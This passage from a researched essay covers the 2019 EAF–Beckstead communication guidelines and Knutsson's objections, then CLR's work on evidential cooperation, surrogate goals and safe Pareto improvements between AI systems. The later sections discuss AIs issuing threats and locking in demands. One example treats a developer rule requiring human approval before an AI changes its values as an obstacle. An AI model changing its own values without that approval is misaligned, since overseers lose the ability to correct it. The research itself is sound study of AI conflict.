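The two documents contain almost the same passage on violence. Beckstead and EAF both refused to accept clear and severe violence in the name of doing good, and said that people who carried it out or advocated it were unwelcome in their community. The rule covers only violence, so it forbids robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause but doesn't apply to a charity director who lies to donors, though both considered such lying wrong. They asked readers to report anyone planning or advocating violence, and to tell them early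 about anyone seriously discussing it, though EAF knew of no actual case.

Beckstead includes "Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems" in his reading list among works that counter extremism, and EAF links to it in its own list when arguing for cooperation. The lists show that both sides found the essay useful, but it appears beside Ord's paper on moral trade and several other works, so they don't show that it produced the agreement.

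### Knutsson's objections

In July 2019, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. Knutsson criticised the documents privately, asked FRI to remove him from its website, and made his criticism public in October. Knutsson (2019) objected to the secrecy, since recipients of both documents were told to ask before sharing them further. EAF professed "full transparency", and Open Philanthropy called openness a core value.

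Knutsson also objected that the guidelines discouraged a legitimate position in philosophy. They clearly affected his own work. His paper "The World Destruction Argument" challenges traditional utilitarians, whose theory seems to require killing everyone if replacing them would produce more total well-being. A journal had already accepted the paper when Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. According to Knutsson, EAF's Jonas Vollmer later said he might have discouraged someone from publishing a forum post about the paper if the post had used the phrase "world destruction".

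In July 2019, the month Torges sent him the guidelines, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million. Beckstead was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. Knutsson also asked whether the grant was partly a way to silence pessimistic views that competed with Beckstead's own.

The documents support part of this account. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, because it thought speculative, suffering-focused ideas could do harm if EAF communicated them carelessly. A major purpose of the two-year grant was to encourage more emphasis on "shared objectives between different value systems". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) explains that EAF expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gives the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The connection between funding and tone is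 therefore documented, as is some involvement by Beckstead in EAF's text, since EAF credits him with the worked examples on violence.

No published document shows that the grant depended on the guidelines. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them. He inferred that Beckstead had helped shape the passage on pessimism, and suspected that EAF had softened its wording between July and September, though he no longer had the July version to check against. His claims about Beckstead's motives are speculation. He presented much of this as suspicion that deserved scrutiny, and said he did not ascribe malice to anyone at EAF or FRI.

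He doubted that fear of violence was the whole reason for the guidelines, since traditional utilitarianism can also justify killing and its supporters seemed less worried about that. But in the documents, Beckstead asked writers on his own side to emphasise moral uncertainty and the dangers of acting alone, and warned that naive consequentialism could cause real harm.

In October and November 2019, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, whether anyone there had told EAF that writing them would bring more money, and whether it had tried to influence what other grantees said about ethics. A communications officer replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson also asked Torges whether Beckstead had edited the text or wanted it to recommend his own dissertation, which EAF had suggested as a source of opposing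 views. Torges said that he could not share more, and then that EAF did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. We can't infer the answers from these refusals, but a simple denial could have weakened the most serious charge, which remained unresolved.

### EAF's reply and the forum debate

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) published its guidelines in December 2019. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, EAF had first waited to hear whether the endorsers of Beckstead's guidelines would agree to their publication. In its annual review, EAF listed its handling of the guidelines, but not the agreement itself, among its mistakes. It said that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the full text sooner.

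A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had thought that EAF was giving up a lot in return for grants. After learning of Beckstead's counterpart guidelines, the reader thought the deal was much better but still lopsided, because suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. People who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so mentioning it is a small concession for them.

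The Effective Altruism Foundation replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's concerns. It added that balanced writing would make suffering-focused ethics more persuasive, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The reader agreed that the arrangement might be fair even if the two sides gave up different things.

The reader was right about the wording. Beckstead asked his side to disclose contested assumptions, whereas EAF asked its side to include some of the best arguments against its position and, where appropriate, to say how widely effective altruists accept them. But a lopsided exchange can still benefit both parties. In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the welfarists, the best concessions are those that require the least sacrifice from the giver, and a mention of s-risks that takes an author one sentence may be very valuable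 to EAF. However, EAF could also make easy concessions, such as condemning violence, and it offered more than those. It may have offered more because it had a weaker bargaining position, since the other side included its prospective funder.

The reader also asked where the limits lay. EAF thought it would be fine to argue that people should work on something other than preventing extinction. It was less sure about arguing for voluntary human extinction, and thought the answer would depend on framing and context.

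### After 2019

EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then, FRI's and EAF's work on s-risks was continuing under the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR postponed the evaluation by a few months. In 2021, after talking to Open Philanthropy staff, CLR extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It admitted that it had put less work into the project than it wanted and planned a more thorough effort for 2022.

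CLR did not mention the guidelines in its 2022 review, and neither did its executive director, Jesse Clifton, in his review of 2023, written after Torges had left. In these reviews, they did not report the promised evaluation or say whether the commitment had lapsed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was still cautious in 2022, however. It said that its care in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach, and that much of its research stayed unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks might be harmful. Without some form of mass outreach, it expected its community to keep growing at its current low rate. The guidelines may have contributed to this caution, but CLR did not mention them when explaining it.

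### The agreement by Tomasik's standards

Tomasik recommends helping rivals when the sacrifice is small, and it was probably small for EAF's research staff. They had already moved from public moral advocacy to research on s-risks, partly because of feedback from other effective altruists. Vollmer and colleagues also noted that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expected, as an empirical matter, that the long-term future would be very positive. These researchers based their case for working on s-risks on moral assumptions or on the neglect of the problem, so they could say less about pessimism without giving up their main argument.

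The sacrifice was much larger for Knutsson, because pessimism was part of his academic subject. In the example of the ten members, asking for restraint stops benefiting the group once the writer loses more than 10 points by it. EAF's managers negotiated an arrangement that would burden independent writers most, while EAF received the grant. They said they did not presume to speak for all suffering-focused people. Knutsson says they told him, in effect, that following the guidelines would probably help him get funding. A narrower request, covering only passages that might encourage violence, would have left most philosophical work unrestricted.

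The other side did give something in return. In the message accompanying the guidelines, Torges told Knutsson that EAF had already commented on important material from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and that Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat in May. The Center on Long-Term Risk recorded 21 participants at that retreat, from institutions including DeepMind and OpenAI. But the retreat took place before Beckstead finished his guidelines, and EAF had been seeking ties with other research groups for years, so some of this help might have come anyway. This is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust.

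Checking compliance was harder for EAF than for its partners. Anyone could see when a suffering-focused author published a bleak essay about the future, but a writer on existential risk who left out s-risks could reply that the audience was not receptive or that the topic did not seem helpful, and Beckstead's conditions would allow it. Secrecy added to the problem because outsiders could not hold either side to the terms before publication. Even after publication, EAF needed to know whether its partners were writing differently. It could have compared how often their main publications discussed s-risks before and after 2019, but CLR's annual reviews through 2023 report no such comparison.

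## Research on conflict and cooperation at CLR, 2017 to 2026

Most of Tomasik's reasons to be nice depend on somebody noticing what you did, but superrationality does not. In the version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk website, Caspar Oesterheld's section presents superrationality as a reason to cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The idea comes from a 1983 column by the writer Douglas Hofstadter in *Scientific American*. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) contains a simplified version of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without consulting each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. A player earns $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But if everyone answers C, they get $38 each, compared with $5 each if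 everyone answers D.

The letter adds that the players reason alike about puzzles of this kind. Hofstadter concludes that a player whose reasoning leads to C should expect the others to reach C the same way, so the real choice is between $38 and $5. The players need not be copies of each other. Suppose choosing C raises your probability that each other player will choose C by d. You then expect to gain $38d and lose $5, so C is the better answer if d is above about 13 percentage points.

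Decision theorists disagree about whether that counts as a reason. Causal decision theorists consider only what an act causes, and one player's letter has no effect on the others. Evidential decision theorists also consider what the act indicates about the rest of the world. Oesterheld rejects the causal view, though he thinks most philosophers hold it. He concedes that no experiment can settle the dispute, because if you win money by cooperating with an exact copy of yourself, a causal theorist can reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway.

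### Why the argument is weak on Earth

Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected, and some of the six cooperators had other motives. One didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Oesterheld gives several reasons for doubting that superrationality matters much between humans. We usually know something about how other people decide, which makes our own choice less informative about theirs. If a reliable postal worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 players have defected, cooperating no longer gives you any useful evidence. Someone deciding whether to save a drowning stranger also learns little from her own choice, since other rescuers' decisions probably have nothing to do with her thoughts about decision theory. There are also too few people on Earth for many weak correlations to add up to much, and most people meet repeatedly,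 so ordinary reciprocity already gives them a reason to cooperate.

In one experiment, however, subjects in a prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. Superrational players would behave like this, because their own choice is evidence of the other player's choice only when they don't already know what the other player chose. The standard explanation is that the subjects were irrational, and Oesterheld himself doubts that people have strong superrational intuitions in daily life.

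### Cooperation with agents one can never meet

Oesterheld therefore applied the argument to distant agents. He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It has five main assumptions:

1. The universe, or a multiverse, contains a vast number of agents who think about this problem much as we do.
2. Many of them have different values, because the same way of reasoning can serve almost any aim.
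3. They care about what happens in our region, and we care about what happens in theirs.
4. Each side can sometimes help the other's values cheaply, and can guess roughly what those values are.
5. Our decision to help is evidence that they will help too, and such evidence is a reason to act.

Suppose you care only about suffering, in a world with little of it left. You can reduce it further, which is worth 1 to you, or help build a happy, artistic and inquisitive society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives among neglected, miserable creatures whom she could help without giving up much of what she wants. If she reasons as you do, she is more likely to help them when you choose to help build the society.

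Oesterheld's basic calculation assumes that n agents with unrelated goals all make the same choice. Each can produce b for its own values, or B for each of k others picked at random. If all help others, each can expect n × (k/n) × B, which is kB. Helping is better whenever kB > b, so agents should give their own values no special priority. Real correlations would be far weaker, but he argues that the large number of agents makes up for this. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

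Your choice is also evidence about what distant agents who share your values will do, so large numbers of agents can't alone settle whether helping other value systems benefits your own. If you divert effort to other people's aims, agents who share your values may do the same. Suppose equally large numbers hold your values and a rival set, and each favour sets back the giver's values by 1 unit and advances the other side's by g units. Let s be the amount by which your helping raises the chance that an agent with your values helps the rival side, and o the amount by which it raises the chance that an agent with the rival values helps yours. You gain only if g × o > s. If o equals s, g only has to be above 1, but if o is a tenth of s, g has to be above 10.

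The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a sceptical post from 2024 based on the concern that agents' decisions may correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. Oesterheld had answered a similar objection by saying that a given decision theory is compatible with all kinds of values. That shows that like-minded agents with other values can exist, but not that the two correlations are equally strong.

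Oesterheld's reply to another objection is better. Suppose a gene causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, while gum itself protects against abscesses. Gum chewers would die of abscesses more often, so a naive evidential reasoner would give up gum and lose its protection. Oesterheld answers that the gene causes both the chewing and the disease, whereas players in Hofstadter's game are linked by following the same reasoning. If the gene works by creating a craving, a decision based on reading the medical studies reveals little about whether one has the gene.

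Nobody knows what distant agents want, or how much weight each should get. Oesterheld thinks everyone should maximise the same sum of all the cooperators' values, weighted so that each cooperator gains equally, but he leaves the exact formula open. Johannes Treutlein later modelled ECL as a bargaining problem and suggested that the cooperators might settle on Nash's solution, the rule Tomasik had used for his ecologists and welfarists.

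If ECL works, it fills two gaps in Tomasik's case. It gives a reason to help those who can never return the favour, and a reason not to cheat in secret, because a secret choice is as much evidence about what distant agents do as a public one. But it offers no reason to help animals, children or anyone else who doesn't reason superrationally, unless some distant cooperator cares about them. Like Tomasik's bargains, it also gives more weight to the powerful.

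### What ECL would change in practice

Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, has given the most detailed account of what altruists might do differently if they accepted ECL. He calls his account speculative. He suggests that people who hope for a very good future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering should do each other favours, and tentatively proposes that each group give the other's values at least 10% of the weight it gives its own. EAF and Beckstead had already tried to arrange this sort of exchange in 2019, for reasons that did not depend on ECL.

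Finnveden also considers someone whose idea of a good future is unusual but whose dislike of suffering is common. If ten times as many distant agents share the dislike as share the idea, and this person's choices are half as informative about them, preventing suffering becomes five times as valuable. Avoiding human extinction becomes slightly less urgent, because aliens might use some of the space that humanity would have settled. He would leave most such decisions to future people, who will know more, and concentrate on making sure they and their AI systems can reason well about the subject.

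In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed ECL as one of its three research programmes, although most of its research was on conflict between AI systems. Emery Cooper studied what ECL implied for choosing causes and designing AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on a model of ECL before leaving for OpenAI. Much of their work remained unpublished. In 2025 CLR was still writing guidance on how to keep AI systems from making serious mistakes in deals with agents they cannot interact with. ECL itself is no longer a research priority, according to CLR's *Overview* of the topic.

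### From rival altruists to rival machines

Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2020), set the direction that CLR has mostly followed since. Its aim is to find ways to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, meaning systems powerful enough to change the course of civilisation.

Tomasik wrote for people who could decide to be considerate towards their rivals, whereas Clifton was concerned with AI systems that might threaten or fight each other. CLR worries most that one AI might deliberately create suffering in a conflict because its opponent wants to prevent suffering, and niceness offers little protection against this.

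Fearon's rival states could go to war because neither could commit to a settlement. AI systems may be much better at making binding commitments, for instance by handing decisions to a program whose code the other side can inspect. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by CLR in April 2026, explains that such an AI could promise to cooperate if and only if its counterpart has made the same promise.

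The same ability could cause a disaster. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to check what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. An escape clause might not solve the problem, because a rival that knew about it could demand more and wait for the other AI to back down. Bargaining can also fail because one side mistakes a real threat for a bluff, or because the two disagree about what division is fair.

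### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Some CLR researchers have looked for ways to make such failures less harmful when they can't be prevented. Oesterheld proposed one, the surrogate goal, in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice threatens the animals that Bob cares about. Bob could have an AI bargain for him and make it care about something otherwise worthless, such as a particular stack of blank paper. If the AI is very slightly more willing to give in to threats against the paper than to threats against the animals, Alice will do better to threaten the paper. If she then carries out her threat, she burns the paper instead of harming the animals. The two kinds of threat have to work almost equally well. If the AI ignored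 threats against the paper, Alice would go back to threatening the animals, and if it gave in to them much more readily, she would gain by making more threats.

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in a 2021 paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as under the original way of bargaining, however that would have turned out. In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them and don't know how the representatives will play. The players can change the game instead of telling the representatives to aim for a particular division, which the players would first have to agree on.

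For example, both players could agree to accept the result of a simulated war in place of a real one, while their representatives bargain as if the war would be real. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. Under this assumption, talks that would have succeeded still succeed on the same terms, and talks that would have failed end in a simulated war.

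Suppose conflict has a probability of 0.2 and each side would lose 10 from it, an expected loss of 2. If the conflict is replaced by a contest in which each side loses 1, the expected loss drops to 0.2 and each side gains 1.8. Neither has to give up any of its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness. But each side gains the full 1.8 only if the change doesn't affect how either side bargains.

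### Why the proviso is hard to secure

An arrangement that makes conflict less damaging also makes it tempting to demand more. If one side no longer fears a loss of 10 and so takes a further 3 from the other, the second side ends up 1.2 worse off than it would be without the arrangement. A side that expects this will refuse to take part.

Harder bargaining can also do damage when the other side has not joined. Suppose an AI expects to use less damaging contests and raises its demands against everyone, so that the probability of conflict doubles to 0.4. Its expected loss is then 0.4 against a rival that has joined and 4 against one that hasn't. If half its rivals have joined, the average loss is 2.2, more than the original 2. With these numbers, at least 56% of rivals must join before the AI's average loss falls below 2.

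DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% knowing that its counterpart would refuse. The AI that raised its demands against everyone also violates foreknowledge independence. Researchers have not yet established whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

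It may also matter whether an AI gets its surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An AI that already has the goal has something to lose when it decides how much to demand. If its designers set the demands first and add the goal later, they may choose recklessly, because they know that any threat will target something they don't care about.

There may also be several possible SPIs, and two sides that insist on different ones face the original bargaining problem again. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé propose a partial solution, in which agents keep their original demands but agree to look for a less destructive outcome if talks fail. For instance, one AI might demand half the control over a successor, while another demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. If both agree to renegotiate in this way, they may instead struggle for control without the device.

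They proved that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each side prefers to renegotiate and can secure at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. Renegotiation guarantees no more than that. The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify how the other side would have acted in different circumstances, which is demanding for real systems.

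### The 2026 agenda

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but thinks people or early AI systems might unintentionally rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

The agenda has three streams. The first tests whether current models endorse commitments that would make SPIs impossible, or misunderstand SPIs when they come up. The second studies when agents would choose to take part in SPIs, and CLR will use the answers to persuade AI companies to keep that option open. The third is preparation for handing some of the research over to AI.

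The results so far are modest. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, researchers had published a brief report on their first model tests and a post on how to think about the game theory, and were building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs. CLR attributed the slow progress to "very limited capacity" and planned a four-week course in August to find and train more researchers. When the agenda appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs would help, which is a reasonable request because the theory's examples are still mostly stylised.

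CLR's other research stream studies how language models acquire harmful personas, with traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and how to prevent it.

### How much of this research goes back to Tomasik

The clearest citation between Tomasik's essay and the later work is in the essay itself, where Oesterheld's section cites his 2017 paper. That paper's reference list has no entry for Tomasik, but a footnote refers readers to Tomasik's "Possible Ways to Promote Compromise" for ideas on how outsiders can encourage cooperation.

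The acknowledgements are stronger evidence of influence. Oesterheld says he came up with the idea after a conversation with Lukas Gloor, then discussed it extensively with Gloor, Tomasik and the researcher Carl Shulman before writing the paper. He also thanks Tomasik, among others, for discussions and comments.

The paper also gives advice much like Tomasik's. Oesterheld recommends leaving a resource to other prominent value systems when they would gain much more from it, and not hurting them for a comparatively small gain. Tomasik's rule has the same two parts and also favours powerful value systems. Oesterheld also quotes a proposal by Ord, about charities cancelling out their spending, that Tomasik had quoted in 2013. The two men had talked at length, so Tomasik probably influenced this advice, although Oesterheld doesn't credit him for it.

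The connection to CLR's later work is weaker. Clifton drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory and formal epistemology. Anyone reading in those fields could have arrived at the problem of bargaining failure without Tomasik. DiGiovanni credits safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) to Oesterheld and Conitzer, and Tomasik is not among the more than a dozen people he thanks for comments or ideas. CLR's short history of surrogate goals begins with Oesterheld in 2016.

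Oesterheld is the main personal link. He contributed to Tomasik's essay, wrote the founding paper on ECL, helped to invent SPIs and advised on the 2026 agenda. But a shared author doesn't show that one idea led to another. Tomasik also asks people to give something up for their rivals, whereas an SPI is meant to leave each side's demands unchanged. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former CLR fellow, gave a talk on SPIs, subtitled "Cooperative Commitments without Compromise", in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) series.
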